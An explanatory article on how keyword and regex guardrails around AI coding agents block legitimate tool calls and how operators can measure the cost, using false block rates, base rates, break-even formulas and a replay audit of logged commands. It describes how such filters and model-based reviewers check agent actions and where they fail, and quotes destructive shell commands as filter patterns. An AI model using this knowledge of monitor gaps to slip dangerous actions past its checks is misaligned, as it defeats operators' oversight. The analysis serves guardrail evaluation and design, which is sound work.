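# Measuring the Helpfulness Cost of Keyword Guardrails on AI Agents

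## What a keyword guardrail does and how it blocks legitimate work

A keyword guardrail is a fixed filter that blocks or flags text that matches a listed word or pattern. Email providers, schools and chat services used such filters long before modern AI, and developers now also place them around AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Each action it proposes is a tool call, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request. The model writes the call as text and ordinary software then carries it out, so a filter can check the text before the call runs.

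Operators (the people or companies that run agents) install these filters to prevent rare but damaging accidents, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a source code directory. But matching words is a rough way to recognise danger, so the same filter also blocks work the user wanted and lets some dangerous actions through. A guardrail's helpfulness cost is the useful work that people lose, receive late or pay more for because the guardrail is in place.

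A filter can run at four points. It can check the user's message before the model reads it, or a proposed tool call before it runs. It can also check what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model reads it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Filters on proposed shell commands are the easiest to follow from start to finish.

### One command, from match to message

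Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the build artifacts, which are files that a compiler can regenerate. The agent proposes the command `rm -rf ./build`. On Unix systems, `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to a whole directory, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. Emanuel and Gordon (2026) use this request in *destructive_command_guard 0.4.5* to illustrate Destructive Command Guard, their open-source filter for coding agents.

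The filter runs as a hook, a small program that the agent software starts before each shell command. It first extracts the command from the data the agent software sends, and lets through any call that is not a shell command. It then shortens program paths, so that `/bin/rm` becomes `rm`. Next, it does a fast search for short keywords such as `git` and `rm`, and allows any command that contains none of them. It checks the remaining commands against a basic set of 34 safe patterns and then 16 destructive ones. It approves a command that matches a safe pattern and denies one that matches a destructive pattern. A command that matches neither list runs.

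The example contains `rm`, so it reaches the patterns. Deletions inside temporary directories count as safe, but `./build` is not a temporary directory. One of the destructive patterns is this regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings:

`rm\s+-[a-zA-Z]*[rR][a-zA-Z]*f[a-zA-Z]*`

The pattern matches the letters `rm`, at least one space, a hyphen, and a run of letters in which an r comes before an f. The command fits this pattern, so the filter denies it. For the same reason, the filter denies `rm -rf ./src`, which would destroy the source code.

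The guardrail returns the denial to the agent software as a short structured message with the decision and a reason. The software does not run the command, and the model receives the reason as text. Emanuel and Gordon attach suggestions to many of their rules, such as verifying the path and running the command by hand for `rm -rf`, or first storing unsaved changes for a Git command that would discard them. The agent can then try another approach, ask the user, or give up.

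In this example, the user had asked for the deletion, the path was right and the files were replaceable. The guardrail stopped a legitimate action, which is called a false block (a false positive in statistics). A person can lift the block with a one-time code from the message, or add the command to an allowlist, a list of patterns to let through without a check. A list of patterns to stop is called a denylist. Emanuel and Gordon's sample allowlist includes the exact command `rm -rf ./build`.

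Other tools have a third verdict between allow and deny. An article by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes Prempti, an experimental filter for coding agents from the team behind the security monitor Falco. Prempti's rules can allow a call, deny it and tell the agent why, or ask the user to approve it. A denial that ends the action is a hard block, while a warning, a quarantine or a request for approval is a soft block, because the action can still go ahead later. Soft blocks disrupt legitimate work less, but they take up the user's attention, and people who see many prompts may start approving them by habit.

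Prempti also has a log-only mode, in which the filter runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. CNCF recommends starting in this mode for a few sessions and adjusting the rules before enforcing them. The mode is also convenient for measuring false blocks, since it collects data without interrupting the user's work.

### Fixed rules and the alternatives to them

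One of Prempti's default rules is a keyword match that denies any shell command containing certain strings, such as `| bash`. Another logs file access outside the project's directory and asks for approval. To apply this second rule, the software has to compare the path in the tool call with the directory in which the agent is working. This is a structured check, meaning a deterministic rule that uses a call's arguments and the state of the system, not just the call's wording. For the deletion example, a structured check might look up whether `./build` holds only files that the project's build process can regenerate.

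A model-based reviewer is an AI model that judges in context whether a proposed action may run. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such reviewers into two groups. Classifiers score the text for harm against a fixed list of categories, and the operator sets the score at which an action is blocked. Generative reviewers, the newer group, use a language model that reads the conversation so far and the proposed action, then writes an analysis and a verdict. The regular expression checks only the command, but a generative reviewer would also see the user's request to delete the build artifacts, and so would have grounds to approve the command.

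Unlike all of these, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach, whatever the text of the command. If the sandbox holds a disposable copy of the project, deleting `./src` affects only that copy. CNCF says explicitly that Prempti is not a sandbox. Prempti acts on tool calls as the agent declares them, not on what the resulting programs do inside the operating system, and its developers present it as a complement to sandboxing.

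Zhou and colleagues describe fixed rules as fast and predictable but unable to reason about whether an action is safe in context. They are concerned with attacks that get past the rules, but the same limitation also causes the rules to block safe actions.

Operators still have practical reasons to keep keyword guardrails. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, so a check that runs on every call has to be quick. Emanuel and Gordon aim to check typical commands in under a millisecond, and their program allows the command if the check takes longer than 200 milliseconds. A model-based reviewer needs another model call for each action, which takes longer and costs money.

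Fixed rules are also easy to audit. Destructive Command Guard can print which rule matched, why the rule exists and how long each stage took, and an allowlist entry can include a written reason and an expiry date. The same command under the same configuration normally gets the same answer, so a developer can check a command against the filter before deployment, without running it, and write an automatic test for the expected answer. Emanuel and Gordon's test script has 120 such cases, including harmless commands. Such tests can show that the rules work as intended, but they don't measure how often the rules interfere with ordinary work, because that depends on which commands agents actually run.

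### Counting the errors

Three rates describe a guardrail's errors. The false block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the guardrail stops. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Precision is the share of blocks that stop a dangerous action. The counts below are invented, but dangerous actions are rare in them, as one would expect from an agent doing ordinary work.

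| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 9,902 | 10,020 |

The false block rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, and the miss rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. Precision is only 18 out of 118, about 15%, so roughly six in seven blocks interrupt legitimate work. A developer who advertises that 99% of legitimate commands pass and a user who complains that most blocks are wrong can both be right, because the developer is counting a share of legitimate commands and the user is counting a share of blocks.

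The cause is the base rate, meaning how common dangerous actions are among all actions. Here it is 20 in 10,020, about 0.2%. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false block rate and *m* the miss rate, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also very small. Catching more of the dangerous actions then raises precision only slightly. A guardrail that stopped all 20 would still have a precision of only 20 in 120, about 17%. Cutting the false blocks from 100 to 10 would raise precision to 18 in 28, or 64%. Ten times as many dangerous actions under the same rules would also raise it to 64%, with 180 correct blocks and 100 false ones. Precision therefore depends on where the filter runs as well as on how good its rules are, so a figure from one workplace may not hold in another.

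Filling in the table requires someone to first sort the actions into legitimate and dangerous, which is most of the work in practice. The table also counts every stop the same, so a request for approval that the user grants in two seconds and a refusal that ends an overnight job are each one false block.

Published figures on real filters are easy to misread for similar reasons. Emanuel and Gordon say that their keyword search immediately clears over 99% of non-destructive commands. If that held for a real stream of commands, the false block rate of the basic rules would be at most 1%, because cleared commands are never checked against the patterns. But they give the figure to make a point about speed and describe no measurement behind it. It also looks high for coding agents, which constantly run harmless Git commands that the search can't clear because they contain the keyword `git`. Even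 if the false block rate were at most 1%, precision could still be as low as the 15% in the table.

### Letters inside a harmless word

The oldest way for a word match to go wrong is called the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in northern England. In 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented residents from opening accounts because four letters in the town's name spell an obscenity. The filter looked for a substring, a run of characters anywhere in the text, regardless of where words begin and end.

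Agent guardrails can have the same fault. CNCF's example Prempti rule is meant to stop commands that feed downloaded text straight into a shell, which would execute it. One of the strings it looks for is `| sh`, which sends text to the shell `sh`. But `| sha256sum` begins with the same characters, and it computes a checksum, a number used to verify that a download arrived intact. As printed, the rule would deny that command too. This is an inference from the rule's wording; CNCF does not report it happening.

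The usual fix is to require a word boundary, so that `sh` matches only when no letter or digit follows it. Substring search is still useful as a first pass. The keyword search in Destructive Command Guard could match `terraform` because it contains `rm`, or `digit` because it contains `git`, but a match at that stage only sends the command on for closer inspection, and the user never notices.

### A dangerous phrase that somebody only mentions

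Programmers write about dangerous commands as well as running them. For example, `git reset --hard` discards unsaved changes in a project tracked by Git, a version-control system. Programmers search documentation for this command, warn colleagues about it in comments, and name it in commit messages, the short notes that describe each saved change. A filter that scans the whole command line for the phrase will block all of these uses.

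Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in 2026, but it led to charges rather than blocked requests. In April, the company stopped letting flat-rate subscriptions cover use of its Claude models through outside agent frameworks such as OpenClaw and moved that use to pay-as-you-go pricing, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). To enforce this, Anthropic had to detect which software a request came from.

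Some users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were then charged extra because the string "HERMES.md" appeared in their project's Git history. Commenters on the forum Hacker News explained that Hermes is an agent similar to OpenClaw. One of them quoted Anthropic's explanation, which was that the charges came from a bug in its detection of outside software, combined with the way Claude Code copies Git information into the system prompt, the background text that the model receives before the user's request. As a result, a mention of the rival tool was treated as use of it. In the same discussion, trq_, a member of the Claude Code team, promised everyone affected a full refund and usage credits worth a month's subscription.

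Several commenters objected less to the keyword match than to the lack of any notice. Users would have known at once that something was wrong if their requests had been refused, but they discovered the switch to a different charge from their invoices. Silent false blocks are also much harder to count than those that produce an error message.

Emanuel and Gordon deal with mentions by working out which parts of a command the shell will execute. Their program marks quoted strings, comments and embedded blocks of text, then builds a tree of the command's structure. It looks for flags such as the `-c` in `bash -c`, which turn a quoted string into code. Every stretch of the command then gets one of seven labels, and the label decides how the patterns apply:

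- Command words and unquoted arguments count as executed, and the program always checks them.
- Code inside a flag such as `bash -c` or `python -c` gets the same full check, because the shell or interpreter will run it.
- Quoted arguments to commands known to be safe get a lower priority that depends on context.
- Single-quoted strings count as data, and the program can skip them.
- Comments never run, so it skips those too.
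- A heredoc, which is a block of text that a command takes as its input, goes to a separate scan.
- Anything the program cannot place counts as executed.

Under this scheme, `grep "git reset --hard" documentation.md` passes because `grep` only searches a file for the phrase, while `bash -c "git reset --hard"` is blocked because `bash` runs the phrase as a command.

The scan for embedded text has three steps. The program first uses quick patterns to check for signs of a heredoc or an inline script. If it finds any, it extracts the text, by default within limits of 50 milliseconds and one megabyte. It then parses the text using the grammar of its programming language and compares the structure, not the raw characters, with the program's rules. If the embedded text is a shell script, the program runs each command inside it through the whole process again.

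By this point the tool is largely a structured check rather than a plain keyword guardrail, and it can fail in a new way, because parsing can run out of time or meet text it cannot interpret. In those cases, Emanuel and Gordon chose to let the command run by default, after a brief check for the worst patterns if time allows. They reason that blocking a legitimate command is more disruptive than missing a dangerous one. Elsewhere in the same document they give the opposite priority for the pattern list, saying that never letting a dangerous command through matters more than avoiding false positives and that a few extra prompts are acceptable. The two policies can coexist, since one covers failed analysis and the other a clear match, but they rest on conflicting judgements about which error is worse, and the document has no measurements that would settle it. Emanuel and Gordon write that labelling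 the parts of a command significantly reduces false positives, but they give no figure.

### The same words for a harmless and a harmful action

Distinguishing commands that will run from quoted text does not help when the same command can be harmful or legitimate. For example, the Git command `git checkout -- .` discards every unsaved edit in the current directory, which might destroy hours of work. But programmers also use it to clean up when `git pull --rebase`, which fetches colleagues' changes and reapplies one's own on top of them, fails partway and leaves the files in disorder.

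Destructive Command Guard blocked the command in both situations. Emanuel and Gordon report that agents routinely got stuck at this point and had to stop and ask a person to type the command for them. No improvement to the pattern could have fixed this, because there was no difference in the text for a pattern to find. (It is also why a fair test of a rule includes harmless and harmful actions with identical wording.)

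The filter now allows the clean-up command while a rebase is under way, which it detects by checking for a directory that Git keeps during a rebase. If the rebase has ended but the files are still in disorder, someone can issue a single-use permit that lasts two minutes by default. Other destructive commands, such as `git reset --hard`, stay blocked in both cases. An unfinished rebase suggests that the clean-up is intended but doesn't prove it, since the project could contain edits that the user wanted to keep.

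Filtering people's names causes the same problem outside programming. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". A press account in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output that blocked the name regardless of context. 404 Media found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat.

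Willison (2024) lists six such names and notes that many belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom the chatbot had invented lurid claims. OpenAI's developer API was unaffected, which suggests the filter was in the consumer apps and not in the model.

If the filter was meant to prevent defamation, it needed to block only false statements about one particular person. It also blocked true statements about that person and any statement about someone else with the same name. 404 Media pointed out that it was not even clear which David Mayer was meant. OpenAI first issued a general statement about privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", as quoted in the AI Incident Database, and a spokesman confirmed a fix. Other names, including Hood's, still produced errors when the Deccan Herald ran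 the story.

### A rule from another setting

Some keyword rules are reasonable in one product but block legitimate work in another. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot shipped with a list of 1,170 blocked words, stored as hashes, which are scrambled codes that conceal the original words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, uncovered the list in 2021. According to NYU's *Banned*, it was meant to stop Copilot from responding to or producing offensive terms, but it also contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". A company might want a general chatbot to avoid such words, but in a programming tool they appear as country names in a drop-down menu or party names in a table of election results.

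In a discussion on GitHub's own forum, *Copilot stops working on gender*, users reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions around the word "gender". One participant works in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories in the data and, as the participant put it, "entirely apolitical". The participants blamed a list of banned words, which fits Dolan-Gavitt's finding. The thread has only eight comments, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

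A command filter that suits one environment can likewise block legitimate work in another. A ban on `git reset --hard` makes sense on a developer's laptop, where unsaved edits may be the only copy of a day's work. On a build server, which fetches a fresh copy of the code, tests it and deletes it, the command is routine cleanup and puts no one's work at risk. Emanuel and Gordon give "CI cleanup" as their sample reason for exempting it (CI, or continuous integration, means these automatic builds). They also let operators switch rule sets on or off for each project, with a production system and a personal experiment as their two examples. Someone then has to decide which rules suit which project, and often they learn that a rule does not fit only when it blocks a legitimate command.

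## From a false block rate to a cost in lost work

A false block rate is measured per tool call, but people give agents whole tasks, which can take a few calls or several hundred. To convert the rate into lost work, an operator has to estimate how many tasks hit a false block and how the block affects them.

### How many tasks run into a false block

Suppose a guardrail falsely blocks a share *p* of legitimate calls, and every call runs the same risk whatever happened to the calls before it. One call passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* calls all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that a task of *n* calls meets at least one false block is therefore

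1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false block rate of *p* = 0.4% for a model-based reviewer on employees' real tool calls. At that rate, a task of 50 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false block, and a task of 200 calls has about a 55% chance. To reduce the chance to 5% for the longer task, the operator would need a rate of about 0.026%, or one call in 3,900.

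### Why false blocks cluster

The formula assumes that calls are independent, which is wrong for a keyword guardrail. A fixed rule always treats the same command the same way, so an agent that repeats a blocked command is blocked again. Projects also differ in the commands they need. If one project's build script contains a listed phrase, every build triggers the rule, while another project may never use the phrase.

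As an invented illustration, suppose that 2% of tasks have a fifth of their calls blocked and the other 98% have none. The average is still 0.4%, but the effect on users is very different:

| 2,000 tasks of 50 calls each | Independent blocks | Clustered blocks |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 400 | 400 |
| Tasks with at least one | about 363 | 40 |
| False blocks per affected task | 1.1 | 10 |

If tasks are equally long, the formula's 18% is the highest possible share of affected tasks, because differences in the block rate between tasks can only lower that share. But the tasks that do run into the rule fare much worse than the formula suggests.

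Measurements on working filters show this repetition. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran harmless conversations through several filters that protect an agent's stored memories. One filter, an AI model that screened each turn, blocked the same three turns (0.4%) in all three runs. Another judged the ten memories the agent retrieved for each question and dropped 2.2% of them. If those drops had been independent, about 20% of questions would have lost at least one memory. Only 14.9% did, because the filter kept dropping the same memories, 2.4 times each on average.

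Bhowmik also tested eight regular expressions for phrases such as "system prompt", running them three times over the same 750 turns. They blocked nothing in the 2,250 checks, but a fixed rule gives the same answer on every pass, so the repeats add no evidence. Zero blocks in 750 turns is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

Agents add to the clustering of blocks by retrying blocked actions. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of a deterministic guard on tool-using agents, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the refusals included explanations, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. False blocks can also recur after a long gap. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a regular-expression guard that blocked a harmless documentation edit because the command quoted a forbidden one, then made the same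 error weeks later.

A single bad rule can also shut down one type of work completely. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. For a retail assistant, the system drafted a rule that blocked certain tools, including the ones that authenticate customers, until the customer had been authenticated. The system caught and repaired the error, but if the rule had gone live, every retail conversation would have been stuck at the start. An airline assistant with its own rules would have been unaffected, so an average over the two assistants would not have accurately described either.

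So an operator should report lost work per task and per type of work, alongside the block rate per call, because one figure can't be converted into another afterwards. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that a model-based reviewer at the coding-software company Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Both figures include correct blocks. You couldn't derive the 7% from the 4%, because allowlists and sandboxing clear most actions before the reviewer sees them, and the agent often finds another route after a block without interrupting the user. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a trained detector set to flag 5% of calls raised a flag in 59% of runs, compared with the 69% or so expected if flags were independent.

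Clustering also makes the estimates less certain than they look. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that a guardrail for coding agents refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 cases, or 19.3%. Treating the 300 cases as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 24%. The published interval, which treats tasks rather than cases as independent, is wider, at 12.7% to 26.7%.

### What one false block costs

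After a false block, the agent may find another way by itself, a person may have to step in, or the task may fail. The expected cost of one false block is

*C* = *R* + *hW* + *aV*

*R* is the cost of the agent's extra attempts. *h* is the chance that a person has to step in, and *W* is the cost of the delay and that person's time. *a* is the chance that the task ends unfinished, and *V* is the value of the finished task. The agent recovers alone with probability 1 − *h* − *a*, in which case the block costs only *R*.

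*R* is usually small but not zero, because the model has to write a call before a filter can refuse it. *DeLoop* (2026) measured this with a blocker that refuses to run repeated calls. Agents used 24,900 tokens (the units in which models process text) per task with the blocker and 23,900 without it, so refusing the calls did not reduce token use. Occasionally, retries take up most of a run. In a trace from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a customer-service agent looking up the status of one order sent the same wrong PIN to the authentication tool 18 times, was refused each time, and ran into the ten-minute limit, although it had already retrieved the status. Those refusals were correct and came from the tool, not from a guardrail, but an agent can get stuck on a false block in the same way.

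*W* varies most. Approving a command may take two seconds if the user is already watching. A user who has moved on to other work also needs time to get back into that work afterwards. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues that puts recovery from an on-screen interruption at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. If the agent stops overnight, the delay lasts until someone checks the screen.

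The chance of recovery depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's engineers say that after a false positive their agent only has to retry once and usually finds an alternative. In *LEANGUARD*, agents recovered from only 9.1% of denials even with an explanation, though many of those denials enforced a real policy. Some agents seem not to recover at all. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested model-based guardrails on agents that act in a physical setting. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With a strict guardrail that had a false positive rate of 26.76%, it completed 45.15%. If every falsely stopped task were lost, the completion rate would be 61.87% × (1 − 0.2676), or 45.3%, which is almost the same as the measured rate.

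A false block can also be harmless if the agent didn't need what the filter withheld. An annotator checked 50 of the memories that Bhowmik's filter had dropped and found 26 relevant to the question, but only three of those drops turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Here is the formula with invented values. Let the extra attempts cost $0.10. A person has to step in after 12% of false blocks, at $8 a time, and 3% end a task worth $50. Then

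*C* = $0.10 + 0.12 × $8 + 0.03 × $50 = $2.56

If the agent runs overnight with nobody to ask, the 12% become failed tasks too, and *C* rises to $7.60, even though the filter and its false block rate haven't changed.

The formula can be inaccurate when blocks cluster, because a user can lose a task only once. At $2.56 each, the 400 false blocks in the table cost $1,024, which is a reasonable estimate if they are scattered across many tasks. If they all fall on 40 tasks and all of those tasks fail, the loss is $2,000 in abandoned work plus $40 in retries, about twice as much.

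Failure is also more likely when a single task has ten blocks. Anthropic's system hands control to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total, or ends the run if it is unattended. If each call has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would occur in about one of every 79,000 tasks of 200 calls. If a fifth of calls are blocked at random, the chance is about 27% in a 50-call task, and a 200-call task would average 40 blocks, twice the total limit. An agent that keeps repeating one blocked command reaches the three-in-a-row limit on its third try.

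### Few dangerous calls among many harmless ones

Whether the lost work is justified depends on how much harm the filter prevents. In another invented case, 10 of 100,000 calls are dangerous. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous calls and 0.4% of the safe ones would stop 9 dangerous calls and about 400 safe ones. About 98% of its blocks would be mistakes, compared with about 86% in the earlier example, where a larger share of calls was dangerous.

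Security researchers know this problem from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000. Intrusion detection systems watch computers for break-ins and raise an alarm when they detect one. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, where the computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions leave traces in about ten records each. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000, even if the system detected every intrusion.

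Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore the alarms well before their number became unmanageable. There were no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that one should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the number of events that could have set off an alarm. For the agent filter above, that means reporting about 44 false blocks per catch rather than 0.4% of calls.

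Axelsson worried that poor precision would leave an officer with a useless alarm. In a guardrail, poor precision also stops work, because an agent cannot ignore a hard block the way an officer can ignore an alarm.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the argument still holds and that the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. For AI agents, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors concerned safe runs. These figures are far below 98%, but the share in daily use is probably higher, because test collections usually contain a much higher proportion of dangerous runs than ordinary work does.

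It is uncertain how rare dangerous calls are in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. The model labeled 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 100,000 calls would include 800 irreversible actions, nearly all of them presumably wanted. The figure of ten dangerous calls is a guess, and the results below depend on it.

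### The break-even rule

Let *H* be the average harm that one correct block prevents, measured in the same units as *C*. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false block rate *f*, a filter prevents harm worth *b*(1 − *m*)*H* per call and causes false blocks costing (1 − *b*)*fC* per call. It pays for itself only if the prevented harm is larger, which means

*H* / *C* > (1 − *b*)*f* / [*b*(1 − *m*)]

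The right-hand side is the number of false blocks per catch. In the example it is 400 / 9, so the filter is worth using only if preventing one harm outweighs about 44 false blocks. As with precision, better detection hardly helps. Catching all ten dangerous calls would lower the threshold only to 40. If one call in 100,000 were dangerous instead of ten, the threshold would rise to about 444 at the original detection rate.

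Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, derived the same condition by comparing the expected cost of responding to an alarm with that of ignoring it. Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so the comparison doesn't require dollar figures. (Spam-filter researchers use similar weights, but there the worse error is losing a legitimate message.) Ulvila and Gaffney simulated an Air Force network with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, and assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At the best setting, their detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised a false alarm in 0.015% of harmless sessions. That is about 3.2 false alarms per catch, far below 500, so responding was clearly worthwhile. Most of the difference from the agent example comes from the false alarm rate, which was about one twenty-seventh of the agent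 example's 0.4%.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on the harm it prevents. With the invented *C* of $2.56, each catch has to save more than about $114 for the filter to be worthwhile. If each dangerous call would delete build files that cost $5 to regenerate, nine catches would save $45 and the false blocks would cost $1,024, so the operator would do better without the filter. If each call would instead destroy the only copy of a week's work, worth $3,000, nine catches would save $27,000, far more than the false blocks cost.

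Real filters contain rules of both kinds, so a filter can pass the break-even test overall even if one of its rules fails. Suppose that nine of the ten dangerous calls would each cause $5 of harm and one would cause $3,000, and that the rule about build files causes 360 of the 400 false blocks. The whole filter prevents about $2,740 of expected harm at a cost of $1,024, so it passes. But the rule about build files costs about $920 and prevents only about $40 of harm. The operator should drop that rule or turn it into a warning, and keep the other. Operators should therefore test each rule separately wherever the logs record which rule fired.

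*H* should also include only the harm that the filter prevents. If a backup would have restored the lost files, the harm is the time the restoration would take. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a severity scale that captures some of this. A reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

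### Harms that are hard to price

The calculation becomes doubtful at the top of that scale, where an agent might publish patients' records or shut down equipment that people depend on. Nobody has a reliable base rate for such events, since a log of 100,000 calls may well contain none. Any figure for the harm is also open to dispute, especially when the people who would suffer are not the ones who save time by using the agent. Ulvila and Gaffney include such cases in the cost of a missed intrusion, with launching a missile and shutting down a power grid as examples, but they don't suggest a figure.

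Putting an enormous price on a dangerous call doesn't solve the problem, because almost any filter then passes, and so does blocking everything. In the running example, a total block would stop the one dangerous call that the filter misses, but it would forfeit all 2,000 tasks, worth $100,000. By this arithmetic, an operator who prices a dangerous call at more than about $99,000 should not run the agent at all. Ulvila and Gaffney's model gives a similar result. At their cost ratio of 500, once more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, the lowest-cost policy is to treat every session as an intrusion.

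One response is to take some harms out of the trade-off. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise value of *H*, but it doesn't affect the estimate of *C*. An operator who won't put a dollar value on a catastrophe can still work out that a rule costs about $1,000 per 100,000 calls, decide whether that is tolerable, and compare the rule with other ways of preventing the same harm. A filter that misses one dangerous call in ten is a weak choice for a harm that must never happen. Withholding the password to the production database would prevent the agent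 from deleting records there however it words the command, but it would also prevent any legitimate work on that database.

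## Replaying logged tool calls through a filter

To use the break-even rule, an operator needs to know how often each rule in a filter stops legitimate work. The easiest way to find out is to run the filter over a log of agents' past tool calls and record which ones it would have stopped. This replay doesn't execute the calls again, so it interrupts nobody. A filter that needs under a millisecond per command can check 40,000 commands in less than a minute. Most of the effort goes into labelling the matches as legitimate or dangerous.

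### An audit of 40,000 calls

Suppose a company has a log of 40,000 shell commands from 800 agent sessions that ran without a filter. (These counts are invented.) It replays the log through the filter, and 320 commands match a rule. A labeller reads each match alongside the user's request and judges that 12 were dangerous and 308 were legitimate. The false block rate is 308 in about 40,000, or 0.77%. Precision is 12 in 320, a little under 4%, so the filter blocks about 26 legitimate commands for each dangerous one.

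Misses are harder to estimate because they are among the 39,680 commands that matched nothing. Reading all of those would take weeks, so the labeller reads a random sample of 1,000. Even if none of the sample is dangerous, that result is compatible with 0.3% of the non-matches being dangerous, or about 119 commands. Since the filter caught 12, its miss rate could be anything from zero to 91%. A better plan is to sample more heavily from commands that delete, overwrite or send something, and then weight the results by how common those commands are. The false block rate hardly depends on the number of misses, since moving 119 commands out of the legitimate total would leave it at 0.77%.

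The next step is to count by rule:

| Rule | Matches | Dangerous | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deletion of a directory (`rm -rf`) | 243 | 3 | 240 |
| All other rules | 77 | 9 | 68 |
| Total | 320 | 12 | 308 |

One rule causes 78% of the false blocks. Suppose the labeller finds that all 240 calls it wrongly blocked delete a directory called `build`, whose contents the compiler can regenerate, and the operator adds an exception for that directory. If the exception works as intended, 68 false blocks remain. The false block rate falls to 0.17%, precision rises to 15% (12 of 80 blocks), and there are fewer than six false blocks per catch.

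Before making the change, the operator should check whether the exception would also release the three dangerous deletions. If it would, the filter loses a quarter of its catches, and the operator has to decide whether three catches are worth 240 false blocks. The operator should also rerun the whole filter instead of subtracting 240 from the total. Many filters stop at the first rule that matches, so some of the 240 commands may also match a later rule and stay blocked.

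The exception needs careful wording because in some projects `build` holds scripts that somebody wrote by hand. A command such as `rm -rf ./build ./src` names two directories, so the exception should apply only if every path in the command is exempt. The operator designed the exception by reading these 240 commands, so it is bound to do well on them, and a fair test needs a log from another month or another team. If all 240 come from one project whose build script clears the directory each time, an exception for that project alone would be as useful and less risky.

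In real filters, too, one rule can produce nearly all the false positives. prodnull's *Evaluation Results*, from a small security project for coding agents, gives counts for four rules that look for suspicious sequences of actions, tested on 208,127 real sessions. Three of the rules produced 5, 0 and 1 false positives, and the project enforces them. The fourth produced 32,887, or 15.8% of sessions, so the project uses it only to give advice. Probably nobody read all 32,887 sessions, so the count presumably treats every match in ordinary use as false. That is a reasonable shortcut where danger is rare, since the share of calls that match can't be much below the false block rate. In the invented audit, the shortcut would give 0.80% instead of 0.77%, without any labelling.

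### How many calls are enough

If a filter blocks none of 500 legitimate calls in a test, its true false block rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. For a true rate of *p*, the chance that 500 independent calls all pass is (1 − *p*)^500, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. At that rate, about a quarter of 50-call tasks would have at least one false block.

If the filter blocks none of *n* legitimate calls, the upper limit on its false-block rate is roughly 3 / *n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 legitimate calls with no false blocks.

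The audit has far more data. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.69% to 0.86% for its false block rate, but the formula is valid only if calls are independent, and false blocks cluster within sessions. If the 308 false blocks are spread evenly over 60 of the 800 sessions, the interval widens to about 0.58% to 0.96%. An operator can calculate such an interval with a clustered bootstrap, in which a program draws 800 sessions at random from the log, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. The program does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Drawing whole sessions instead of single calls keeps the clusters intact.

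### When labellers disagree

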